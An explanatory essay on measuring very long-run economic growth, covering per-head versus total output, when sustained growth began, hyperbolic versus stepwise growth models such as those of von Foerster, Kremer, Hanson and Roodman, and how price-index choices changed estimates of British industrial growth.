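Even the 17 percent is doubtful, because De Long derived early incomes from population growth. De Long's 2022 lecture relied on skeletons instead and put average income at $1,200 before farming and $900 in the agrarian age. The lecture's population figures rise from 2 million ten thousand years ago to 200 million in AD 150, which would mean that total output grew 75-fold while average income fell by a quarter. The version of the 1998 paper that Equitable Growth published gives the kind of evidence behind these income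 estimates: men averaged about 69 inches (175 cm) shortly before farming and 63 inches in later preindustrial societies. The 63-inch figure is disputed, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

The estimated rise in income since the agrarian age also depends on the income assumed for that age. In *Rethinking Productivity Growth* (2017), De Long estimated that the average person is about 20 times richer now, with output of $30 a day compared with less than $1.50 then. The lecture's figures imply about 13 times, because the agrarian estimate rose to $2.50 a day while the modern one barely changed, at $32.

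The choice between total and per-head output explains a long-running disagreement about whether anything happened before the Industrial Revolution. The economist Steven Landsburg wrote in 2007 that modern humans appeared about 100,000 years ago and "for the next 99,800 years or so, nothing happened". He meant the quality of ordinary lives, and said farming had little effect on it. De Long replies in *The False Calm Before Steam* that people were steadily becoming more capable, but population growth used up the gains.

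As a compromise, De Long measures technology with an index:

*H* = *y* × √*P*

where *y* is average income and *P* is population. The reason for including population is that supporting more people on the same land at the same income takes better technology. The reason for the square root is that more people also means more workers, so technology doesn't have to improve in full proportion. Raising *P* to the power 0 would give income per head, and raising it to the power 1 would give total output. De Long doesn't insist on one half, but asks critics whether they have a better idea.

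This exponent decides how farming compares with industry. The following multiples use the 1998 series without new goods:

| Period | Output per head (power 0) | Index *H* (power ½) | Total output (power 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 1.2 | 7.7 | 50 |
| 1800 to 2000 | 8.5 | 22 | 59 |

Total output grew by similar multiples in the two periods, although one lasted fifty times as long, while almost all the growth in output per head came in the later period. Landsburg's claim is therefore reasonable for living standards, and De Long's is reasonable for humanity's total capacity, at least to produce necessities and conveniences. De Long has found no way to include new luxuries, culture or the technology of domination in the index.

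In De Long's more recent figures, the index rises about 16-fold from 8000 BC to 1870 and 27-fold from 1870 to 2024. Even though the index counts early societies' ability to support more people, the larger increase came after 1870.

### The world average and the first country to take off

According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, world output per head grew by 1,271 percent, or nearly 14-fold, between 1820 and 2020. The world economy as a whole began to speed up in 1820, but modern growth began earlier, in places too small to move the world average.

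Suppose a country has 1 percent of the world's people and twice the average income, so that it produces 2 percent of world output. If its income per head doubles over a century while nothing changes elsewhere, world output rises by 2 percent. That is about 0.02 percent a year, too little to detect in any estimate for the period. A decline in a large country could easily offset it.

Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, compare output per head in the richest parts of Europe and China. In the eleventh century, Britain's was less than half that of the region around Kaifeng, the Chinese capital. Output per head in Britain and the Netherlands has trended upward since the mid-fourteenth century, while the other European countries in the study show no trend growth between 1300 and 1800. The Yangzi Delta, by then China's richest region, kept pace with north-western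 Europe until about 1700 and then began a long decline. India's output per head also fell during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. China had about 160 million people in 1600, compared with Japan's 17 million, so changes in China's output per head strongly affected any world average.

England's own starting date is a matter of dispute. The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues cut its population by half, and wages rose. That could have happened without any better technology, because the survivors had more land each. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate the two causes with a model whose simplest form is

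*W* = (1 − *α*) × *A* × (*Z* / *L*)^*α*

Here *W* is the real wage, *A* is productivity, *Z* is the fixed amount of land, *L* is the number of workers, and *α* measures how much the scarcity of land matters. If *α* were one half, halving the number of workers would raise wages by 41 percent with no change in *A*. Productivity growth raises wages above the level we would predict from the number of workers.

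By 1630 England had returned to almost exactly the population and wages of 1300. This suggests productivity had barely changed, since the same number of people would have earned more if it had risen. After 1630 population and wages began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

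Broadberry and Zhai disagree with Bouscasse and colleagues about the aftermath of the plague. They find strong productivity growth in Britain at that time, followed by continuous growth from the mid-seventeenth century. Their figures come from national accounts, which historians build from records such as farm accounts and customs returns, while Bouscasse and colleagues rely mainly on wages and population. Both studies still place the start of sustained growth in Britain well before steam power could have mattered much, and roughly two centuries before the world average began to speed up. In De Long's index, the great jump in the world's growth rate comes later still, in 1870.

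The average also hides how unevenly growth spread afterwards. Mali's output per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Britain's output per head therefore grew by a factor about five times as large as Mali's. The paper argues that AI could widen such gaps again if poor countries automate later than rich ones. Its central scenario assumes a ten-year lag and eventual automation of the whole economy. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. If something like that happened, a world average would understate the change in the leading economies and overstate it for billions of people elsewhere.

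### How much of all output is recent?

Another way to express the growth of output is to add up everything people have ever produced and ask how much of it is recent. *The Economist* did this in 2011 for the period since AD 1, and Conversable Economist's *The Economist has an elegant picture* (2011), a blog post, reports the results:

| Period | Share of all output since AD 1 | Share of all years of human life since AD 1 |
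|---|---|---|
| AD 1 to 1900 | 22% | 66% |
| Twentieth century | 55% | 28% |
| 2001 to 2010 | 23% | 6% |

The first row is the total minus the other two rows. More than three-quarters of the output came from the last 110 years of the period. Population growth explains only part of this. Dividing each period's share of output by its share of years of life shows that output per year of life was between 11 and 12 times as high in 2001–2010 as the average before 1900.

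These shares are striking, but any economy that grows steadily for long enough has similar ones. If growth has always been *g* a year, the last *T* years account for

1 − 1 / (1 + *g*)^*T*

of everything ever produced. At 3 percent, half of all output comes from the latest 23 years, and this is true at whatever date one does the sum. World output grew by about 3.6 percent a year between 2000 and 2010. Had it always grown at that rate, the decade would have accounted for 30 percent of all output, more than the 23 percent that *The Economist* found. The actual share is lower because growth used to be slower, which leaves the distant past with a larger part of the total.

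If the latest decade accounts for a large share of all output to date, recent growth has been fast. At the average growth rate between AD 1 and 1800, that share would be only about 1 percent. But a large share doesn't show that growth has accelerated, since steady growth at today's rate would make the share even larger.

Each period's share of cumulative output also depends on the starting date. If growth was steady between the dates in De Long's full table, the twentieth century produced about 74 percent of all output from AD 1 to 2000, before adjusting for new goods. Counting from one million BC lowers its share to 59 percent. Foragers before 10,000 BC produced very little each year, but over 990,000 years their output adds up to about 16 percent of the total. Adjusting for new goods lowers their share to 7 percent and raises the twentieth century's to 82 percent.

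Cumulative output does not measure wealth, because people consumed most of it soon after producing it. The total is more relevant to things that build up over time, such as carbon dioxide from burning coal.

### Which comparison suits which question

All these comparisons use an earlier date as the baseline, so they don't show what would have happened without a particular technology. Within that limit, the best starting date depends on the question.

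| Question | Suitable comparison | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How much more does humanity produce in total? | Multiple of total output since a stated date | Errors in the first population figure carry over in full |
| How much richer is the average person? | Multiple of output per head | Ancient incomes are mostly assumptions |
| How much more capable has humanity become? | An index that combines income and population | The weight on population is a judgement |
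| How fast was the change for those living through it? | Growth rate over a generation or a century | Averages over thousands of years hide booms and collapses |
| When did a new kind of growth begin? | Productivity in the leading economy | A fall in population can look like progress |
| When did growth reach most people? | Output per head, country by country | A world average can rise while many countries fall behind |
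| How much more material does the economy use? | Difference in total output, or better, tonnes | The latest period nearly always looks largest |

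## Did growth come in jumps or along one accelerating curve?

Before farming, world output took between 140,000 and 230,000 years to double, depending on the estimates used. It now takes about 20 years. Some researchers attribute the difference to a few jumps, each from one steady growth rate to a much higher one. Others see a single curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, with farming and the Industrial Revolution as bumps in a trend already under way.

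### Why an accelerating curve reaches infinity

Under steady growth, the growth rate is the same whatever the size of the economy. On the accelerating curve, it rises with size:

*g* = *s* × *Y*^*B*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *Y* is output, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly size affects growth. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles in size.

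With *B* = 1, output rises each year by *s* × *Y*². It follows that 1/*Y* falls by the same amount, *s*, every year:

1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₀ − *s* × *t*

Because 1/*Y* falls by a fixed amount *s* each year, it reaches zero after 1/(*s* × *Y*₀) years, at which point *Y* is infinite. The starting growth rate is *s* × *Y*₀, so an economy growing at 2 percent would reach infinite output in 1/0.02 = 50 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25), so infinitely many fit into the 50 years.

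This is hyperbolic growth. For any *B* above zero, output in the model becomes infinite in 1/(*B* × *g*) years, so a smaller *B* postpones that date without removing it. Output is proportional to 1/*T*^(1/*B*), where *T* is the number of years left.

No real economy becomes infinite, and the infinity arises partly because the model treats growth as perfectly continuous. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) points out that if growth happens in steps of fixed length, the same rule produces enormous numbers but never an infinite one. One can still test whether *B* has been above zero for most of history.

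### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this kind to world population. Animals usually multiply more slowly as they become crowded, because they compete for food. People can communicate and form coalitions, so von Foerster and colleagues thought a larger human population might grow faster. From 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, they obtained

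*N* = 179 billion / *T*^0.99

where *N* is population and *T* is the number of years before 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That date falls in mid-November 2026. They chose Friday the 13th as a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. They also followed the curve backwards for fun, and found that the first human being had lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

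They did not expect an infinite population either. The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", some means of holding the birth rate down. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster's interest was in this kind of self-regulation.

On November 13, 2026, a little over 8 billion people were alive. By the formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Yet the formula had worked well for three decades. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby could still title an article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and a historian whom Gibbs interviewed dates the formula's failure to around 1993.

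The formula's growth rate became inaccurate much earlier. For 1993, the formula gives about 5.5 billion people, close to the true number, but growth of 2.9 percent a year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that actual growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and then declined. So a curve can match the level of population for 25 years after it stops describing how population grows. The same could happen with a curve fitted to GDP.

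### More people, more ideas

In 1993 Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for the curve. Anyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so if each person is equally likely to have one, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. In a Malthusian economy, better technology leads to more people, who have more ideas.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a long review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum with a debate beneath it, discusses a general form of Kremer's equation:

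*dA*/*dt* = *a* × *P*^*b* × *A*^*c*

*A* is the level of technology, *P* is population, and *c* measures how much existing technology helps people find more. If *b* and *c* are both 1, technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Population growth follows technology, so population's growth rate is also proportional to population, which is the case *B* = 1. If existing technology doesn't help (*c* = 0), population's growth rate is proportional to *P*^(2/3) and the curve still reaches infinity.

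In the model, the pace of innovation depends almost entirely on the number of people, which Garfinkel finds hard to believe. It implies that if new ideas get slightly harder to find as technology advances, 8 billion foragers with the tools of 10,000 BC would soon have innovated faster than the modern world does. He concedes that this example stretches the theory unfairly. In a reply under the post, David Roodman says that economists' "technology" includes institutions and culture, which might also improve faster when more societies are experimenting.

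Kremer's mechanism relies on people having more children as output rises. Once richer people chose smaller families, population stopped following the accelerating curve. Output could in principle still follow it if people put some of what they produce into research instead.

### Hanson's three modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models the record as a series of jumps. Hanson used De Long's preferred GDP series, but with different population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC and a start at two million BC. In Hanson's preferred model, three sectors each grow at their own steady rate, and the economy's growth rate changes when a faster sector overtakes a slower one.

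The simplest way to combine the sectors is to add them up, but then every changeover happens at a similar pace. Hanson combined an old sector *x* and a new sector *z* as

(*x*^*a* + *z*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

With *a* = 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher *a* makes the changeover abrupt, and an *a* close to zero spreads it over a long time. The best fit has *a* = 2.4 for the move to farming, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. It has *a* = 0.094 for the move to industry, where each sector helped the other.

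| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The mode before hunting measures brain size rather than economic output. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

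Hanson considered what would happen if growth jumped again by a similar amount. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each of the three earlier speed-ups suggests that the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In one illustration, a new growth mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had from two million BC until then.

The projection depends heavily on the 6.3-year doubling time, which means growth of nearly 12 percent a year, a pace the world economy has never reached. In Hanson's model, this is because the world is in the middle of a slow changeover, with the old and new sectors equally large in 2020. Growth should then be halfway between the two sectors' rates, or about 5.5 percent a year, and rising. World GDP grew by 3.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2025. The comparison is slightly unfair because De Long's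 preferred series raises modern growth to allow for new goods. But that adjustment also helps to produce the short doubling time, since output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century with it and 19-fold without it.

A plain sum of four exponentials fits almost as well as Hanson's preferred model, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but gives a much wider range for the next doubling time, from under three weeks to four years. The sum did better when Hanson fitted both models to data up to 1900 only. It predicted 35-fold growth over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred model predicted 22-fold because it put the move to industry 40 years too late. Hanson concludes that the models are worse at predicting dates than growth rates. That seems right, since one way of dating the next jump from past ones gives 1976 or 1996, and no jump came in either year.

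The best hyperbola for the same data had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. The closer fit of Hanson's models is weaker evidence for jumps than it seems, because each model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. One would expect the models to fit more closely even if the jumps were not real.

### Roodman's random curve

Plagues, wars and lucky inventions push economic history off any smooth curve, and their effects carry over into later centuries. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) adds such shocks to the accelerating curve. In its model, the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy, while random shocks push output up or down. Because each shock changes the size of the economy, it affects all later growth.

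The series runs from 10,000 BC to 2019. It starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by Maddison's subsistence income of $400 per person. Roodman's estimate of *B* is about 0.55, well above zero but well below Kremer's 1.

Roodman used the fitted model to generate alternative histories. In one of the first twenty, growth explodes before 3000 BC, and in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000. When the runs start from 10,000 BC, the median date for an explosion is 1527. When they start from actual output in 2019, it is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that no explosion ever comes is 1 in 10^69. These odds hold only if the model is correct. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defends the accelerating curve in the debate under Garfinkel's post, says neither he nor Roodman trusts them, because the model treats shocks as independent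 while real stagnation tends to persist.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820, at $741 billion, was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations that started in 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. If the model were right, three such results in a row would occur among his 14 dates only about 1 percent of the time. The four observations since 1990 are low relative to the simulations, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

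That second gap has widened since Roodman published. His fitted line without shocks, reconstructed from two values he gives, puts output in 2025 at about $122 trillion in 1990 dollars, growing by 8 percent a year. Extending his figure for 2000 with World Bank growth rates gives about $84 trillion for 2025, and growth that year was 3.4 percent.

The accelerating curve nevertheless has a basis in standard growth theory. Roodman illustrates it with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four in a generation, output rises to 4, because doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. Investment also quadruples, so in the next generation it adds 4 units to each input, raising it from 2 to 6. Tripling all four inputs multiplies output by 9, to 36. The economist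 Robert Solow's classic model avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people invest in it.

When Roodman added a stock of natural resources that production uses up, output in his model still exploded but then collapsed. He therefore reads the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and does not treat 2047 as a forecast.

### Did growth speed up before 1500?

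If growth followed one accelerating curve, it should have been speeding up for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. That period is the most useful one to examine, because both sides agree that growth sped up afterwards. Garfinkel uses an imaginary economy to show how fitting the equation to all of history can mislead. The economy doesn't grow at all until 1700, then grows by a steady 2 percent a year. Fitting the equation to its whole history gives a *B* above zero, even though its growth rate changed only once, in a single jump.

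The next table compares growth in De Long's series, without the adjustment for new goods, to growth on Roodman's fitted line. The last figure in the middle column comes from the World Bank.

| Period | Growth per year, estimated | Growth per year, Roodman's line |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 0.007% | 0.02% |
| 5000 to 1000 BC | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 0.11% | 0.07% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 0.06% | 0.12% |
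| 1000 to 1500 | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| 1500 to 1800 | 0.36% | 0.48% |
| 1800 to 1900 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 1900 to 1990 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 2000 to 2025 | 3.4% | 5.6% |

Between 5000 BC and 1500, the economy became more than a hundred times larger. The growth rate on the line rises about sixfold over that period, but the estimated rates go up and down without a clear trend. In the estimates, all the lasting acceleration before 1500 comes from the step around 5000 BC.

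Garfinkel found the same thing in the population data. He started in 10,000 BC, added one observation at a time, and estimated *B* at each stage. *B* was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. For the data up to 1700, its range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Giving more weight to observations that cover longer periods made *B* significant for most of the record, but this result was mainly due to the single observation for 10,000 to 5000 BC and disappeared when he removed it.

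Garfinkel thinks the data are too poor to show anything, so he does not conclude that growth was steady. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. McEvedy and Jones's preference for an exponential curve may also have hidden some acceleration. Archaeologists' counts of radiocarbon-dated remains offer independent evidence, and many show sharp growth when a region took up intensive farming, followed by a plateau or a decline. But Garfinkel judged these studies from their published graphs, and Christiano doubts that such counts can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind.

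Roodman's main objection is that Garfinkel often tests whether *B* equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to an explosion. The objection is fair, and Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 is just outside Garfinkel's range for population. But that range includes zero, so the early data can't show whether *B* is above zero.

Christiano agrees that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but still thinks the accelerating curve is well supported. It has fewer adjustable parameters, and after 1500, the only period with decent data, the growth rate rose over several centuries instead of switching from one steady rate to another. He also calculates that if population had grown as fast in the 10,000 years before AD 1 as it did between AD 1 and 1700, when it grew about fivefold, it would have increased 13,000-fold. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at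 some point. But if the AD 1 figure is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase, which is not far from the 42-fold increase in De Long's table.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the accelerating pattern a reasonable but ambiguous fit. He has used that pattern to argue that this century may be unusually important.

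### How baselines enter the fits

The results also depend on where each researcher starts, which series they use and how they draw the chart. Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, makes the strongest case that the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of growth at all. He plots 1/GDP from Maddison's figures, which should give a straight line if *B* = 1, and finds a straight line from AD 1000 to 1955, with no bend at the Industrial Revolution.

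The line starts in AD 1000 because the figure for AD 1 is 77 percent above the curve. Much of the remaining data before 1820 comes from growth rates that Maddison assumed. Plotting 1/GDP also makes errors in the modern period almost invisible. For 1900, Nielsen's formula gives about $1.6 trillion, about a fifth below the $2.05 trillion in De Long's series without new goods, which uses Maddison's incomes. On the chart, that gap is less than 2 percent of the line's height in AD 1000.

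The shape of the curve depends on whether it measures population or GDP. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes population as proportional to 1/*T*, but Maddison's world GDP from AD 1 to 1973 as proportional to 1/*T*². The GDP curve corresponds to a *B* of one half, which is close to Roodman's estimate and far from Nielsen's assumption of 1.

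Whether a break appears can depend on the starting date. Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits population from 10,000 BC onwards. It finds that growth was close to exponential until 3000 BC, then slowly accelerated, and around 1693 switched to a different curve on which population grew about four times as fast. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) likewise finds that a hyperbola best describes the first 290 years of the industrial era, and that the pattern has reversed in the last six decades. Other studies fit single hyperbolas to longer periods. *Hominid evolution* (2010) goes back to the Palaeolithic, and Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* uses both population and economic data.

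| Source | Series | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | GDP, AD 1000 to 1955 | 1972 |
| Hanson (rejected alternative) | GDP, 2 million BC to 2000 | 2004 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 1 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |
| *Hominid evolution* | Population since the Palaeolithic | about 2040 |
| Roodman | GDP, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 |
| *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* | Population and economic data | 2052 |
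| Yakovenko | Population, 10,000 BC to 1700 | 3130 |

Most of these dates are close together, but this is weak evidence that they mean anything. The time left on a hyperbola is 1/(*B* × *g*), so any such curve that matches modern growth of 2 to 4 percent must end within decades, or a century at most. Only the fit that stops in 1700 doesn't have to match modern growth, and its date is eleven centuries later.

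A logarithmic time axis needs a reference date. Roodman plots output against the number of years before 2047, with both axes logarithmic, so that a hyperbola becomes a straight line. The farming and industrial revolutions show up only as gentle ripples. But the vertical axis covers a 46,000-fold range, so an economy twice as large as predicted sits above the line by only about 6 percent of the chart's height. The 2047 date comes from the fitted model itself. If Roodman had counted back from 2100, the recent past would take up less room and the same data would bend upwards. Hanson used 2050, which he calls somewhat arbitrary, and added a chart of growth rates against the size of the economy, which needs no reference date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the same kind of chart and finds that growth rates rise roughly in line with size, but the chart covers the whole record,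 so a jump in the modern period could produce much of the pattern.

### A break or a ripple?

Britain industrialized first, although China had roughly 30 times as many people and comparable technology. If population size drives growth, one would expect the Industrial Revolution to have begun in a large society. Yet historians usually credit China with very little technological progress in the period. Estimates cited in the debate under Garfinkel's post suggest that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, while income per head fell by about a quarter. South Korea's economy has also grown far faster than North Korea's for much of their history, which shows that institutions can hold growth back for decades, whatever the size of the population.

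Christiano answers that a few centuries are noise on a curve covering 12,000 years, and that China might well have industrialised later. This defence is consistent, but it makes the curve compatible with almost any date for the Industrial Revolution, so the curve is of little use in explaining it.

A break in the growth rate need not have been sudden. Anton Howes, an economic historian, argues that each invention raises output quickly at first and then less and less as it runs out of places to spread. The apparently smooth curve is made up of many such bursts close together. A great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. A break also need not have a single cause, such as coal. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1693 to fossil fuels, but Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century,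 and that American crops such as maize and potatoes probably explain much of the earlier rise in population.

On balance, the Industrial Revolution was a break from earlier growth, though it took several centuries. The estimates show no sustained acceleration between 5000 BC and 1500, but this is weak evidence because the early figures are so poor. Growth in the nineteenth century was also faster than even a model designed to accelerate predicts. This evidence is stronger because it relies mostly on better data and comes from a researcher who was testing the opposite view.

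This does not rule out another acceleration. Hanson's jumps lead to a more extreme projection for the next few decades than Roodman's curve, and Garfinkel thinks a naive forecast from two past jumps would put the chance of a third above one half, depending on one's starting assumptions. But neither model is much help in predicting when another acceleration would come, because Hanson's rests on only two jumps and growth has been below Roodman's curve since 1990.

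## How does the choice of prices change measured growth?

Hanson and Roodman both fitted their models to real GDP, which depends on a set of prices. Loaves of bread and hours of lamplight have no common unit, so statisticians multiply each quantity by a price and add up the money. To measure growth, they choose one year's prices and hold them fixed while the quantities change.

If the output of every good grows by the same percentage, real GDP grows by that percentage at any prices. The choice of prices matters when some goods become much cheaper relative to others and people buy far more of them, as often happens with a new technology. Measured growth is then faster at early prices than at late prices, because early prices give those goods more weight.

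### Bread and light

Consider an economy that makes only bread and light.

| | Loaves of bread | Price of a loaf | Units of light | Price of a unit of light | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90 | $1 | 1 | $10 | $100 |
| Last year | 180 | $1 | 1,000 | $0.02 | $200 |

A Laspeyres index values the output of both years at the first year's prices:

*L* = Σ(*p*₀ × *q*₁) / Σ(*p*₀ × *q*₀)

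Here *p* is a price, *q* is a quantity, 0 marks the first year and 1 the last, and Σ means adding up over all goods. In the example, output grows about 102-fold:

(180 × $1 + 1,000 × $10) / (90 × $1 + 1 × $10) = $10,180 / $100 ≈ 102

A Paasche index uses the last year's prices instead:

*P* = Σ(*p*₁ × *q*₁) / Σ(*p*₁ × *q*₀)

Output then grows only 2.2-fold:

(180 × $1 + 1,000 × $0.02) / (90 × $1 + 1 × $0.02) = $200 / $90.02 ≈ 2.2

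The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two:

*F* = √(*L* × *P*) = √(101.8 × 2.22) ≈ 15

The highest result is 46 times the lowest, though both are calculated correctly. The Laspeyres index values the thousand units of light at $10 each, but the whole economy earned only $100 in the first year and could not have bought them at that price. The Paasche index values the first year's single unit at 2 cents, even though it sold for $10.

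Dividing nominal GDP by a price index to remove inflation involves the same choice, because picking an index also picks a set of weights for output. In the example, spending doubled. The first year's basket of goods fell 10 percent in price, from $100 to $90.02, and dividing 2 by 0.9002 gives 2.2-fold growth. The last year's basket fell 98 percent, from $10,180 to $200, and dividing 2 by 0.0196 gives 102-fold growth.

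### Linking short periods

A chain-weighted index avoids comparing distant years directly. It measures growth between each pair of neighbouring years, using prices from those years, and multiplies the results:

*C* = *F*₀₁ × *F*₁₂ × *F*₂₃ × …

Suppose the quantities and prices in the example change at steady rates. The next table shows total growth when a statistician divides the period into more and more links.

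| Number of links | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 2.2 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

With enough links, the formulas nearly agree, because prices hardly change within any one of them. People in this economy always spend a tenth of their money on light, so light always has a weight of one tenth:

2^0.9 × 1,000^0.1 ≈ 1.87 × 2.00 ≈ 3.7

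The Fisher index, which averages the two extreme answers, gives 15 when calculated from the end years alone, so it is a poor substitute for data on the years between them. Chaining also has weaknesses, because the result can depend on the order in which inventions arrive, and no link can include a good that had no price in the earlier year.

The choice of prices mostly affects the last two centuries of the long GDP series. Before 1500, estimates of world GDP mostly track population, so the choice makes little difference. Industrial growth was much more uneven, with some goods becoming hundreds of times cheaper while the prices of others barely changed. In a comparison of the farming and industrial revolutions, the choice of prices therefore mainly affects the growth measured for the industrial one.

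### Cotton and the Industrial Revolution

British cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815. Iron output grew 4.5-fold, and most other industries grew by between 40 and 200 percent. The measured growth of industry as a whole depends heavily on the weight given to cotton. A 23-fold increase adds 132 percentage points to total growth if cotton starts with a weight of 6 percent, and 264 points if it starts with 12 percent.

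Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of British industrial production and Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 estimates of national income made growth look fast. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised both downwards. According to *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British industrial revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2003), Crafts found that Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real ones, and Harley found that Hoffmann had given cotton too much weight.

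Using new indices, Harley (1982) concluded in *British Industrialization Before 1841* that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates indicated. Because the later level of output was better known, slower growth implied a higher starting point, with industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century nearly twice as high as economists had assumed.

One of Harley's examples, cotton, closely resembles the light in the bread economy. Deane and Cole's index of textile production appears to combine cotton, wool and other textiles using weights from 1801. Cotton then became much cheaper. By 1841 it made up about three quarters of the index but only about 40 percent of the value added by the textile industries. A 10 percent rise in cotton output would then have raised the index by 7.5 percent, compared with 4 percent using weights from 1841. Hoffmann knew that weights mattered,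 but according to Harley he never investigated how much his own choice of weights affected his results.

The next table gives the growth of total output in percent per year. The first column of estimates comes from Charles Feinstein, who relied on Deane and Cole. The last column comes from *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019), which uses newer estimates by Stephen Broadberry and coauthors.

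| Period | Feinstein, 1981 | Crafts, 1985 | Crafts and Harley, 1992 | Crafts, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 to 1800 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 1.2 |
| 1800 to 1830 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1830 to 1860 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 (to 1856) |

The start and end years differ slightly between the studies. The largest change is in the middle row. At 2.7 percent a year, the economy would have grown 2.2-fold in thirty years, but at 1.6 percent it grew 1.6-fold. The effect on productivity is even larger, because the estimates of labour hardly changed. Feinstein's figures imply that output per worker rose 47 percent over those thirty years, while the new ones imply that output per hour rose 9 percent.

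The choice of price year explains only part of this revision. Hoffmann also assumed that industries without data had grown at the average rate of the others, which roughly doubled the effective weights of cotton and iron. That assumption was doubtful, and changing the price year would not have fixed it. Crafts explains the slower growth rates by the small part of the economy that the dramatic changes affected. The slower rates do not mean that cotton technology improved less than people had thought.

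The revision had many critics. Antràs and Voth report that Julian Hoppit doubted that the evidence on each industry's value added was good enough to supply weights. R. V. Jackson argued for giving faster-growing industries more weight and dated the acceleration of industry to the 1780s, a result that Crafts and Harley accepted as a possible reading of the data. Javier Cuenca Esteban used customs records to argue for different cotton prices, which would make total growth much faster, but other historians have not generally accepted these prices as better. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson distrusted the whole exercise and thought the revolutionary changes were elsewhere, such as in regional specialisation and the work of women and children.

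As a check, Antràs and Voth estimated productivity from what people earned instead of what industries produced. All income goes to workers, landowners or the owners of capital, so if wages, rents and returns on capital all rise faster than prices, the economy must be getting more from the same resources. They too found slow productivity growth, with a modest acceleration after 1800. Their method needs no weight for cotton output, but it still needs a price index to turn money wages into real ones, and they call all the available indices for the period highly imperfect.

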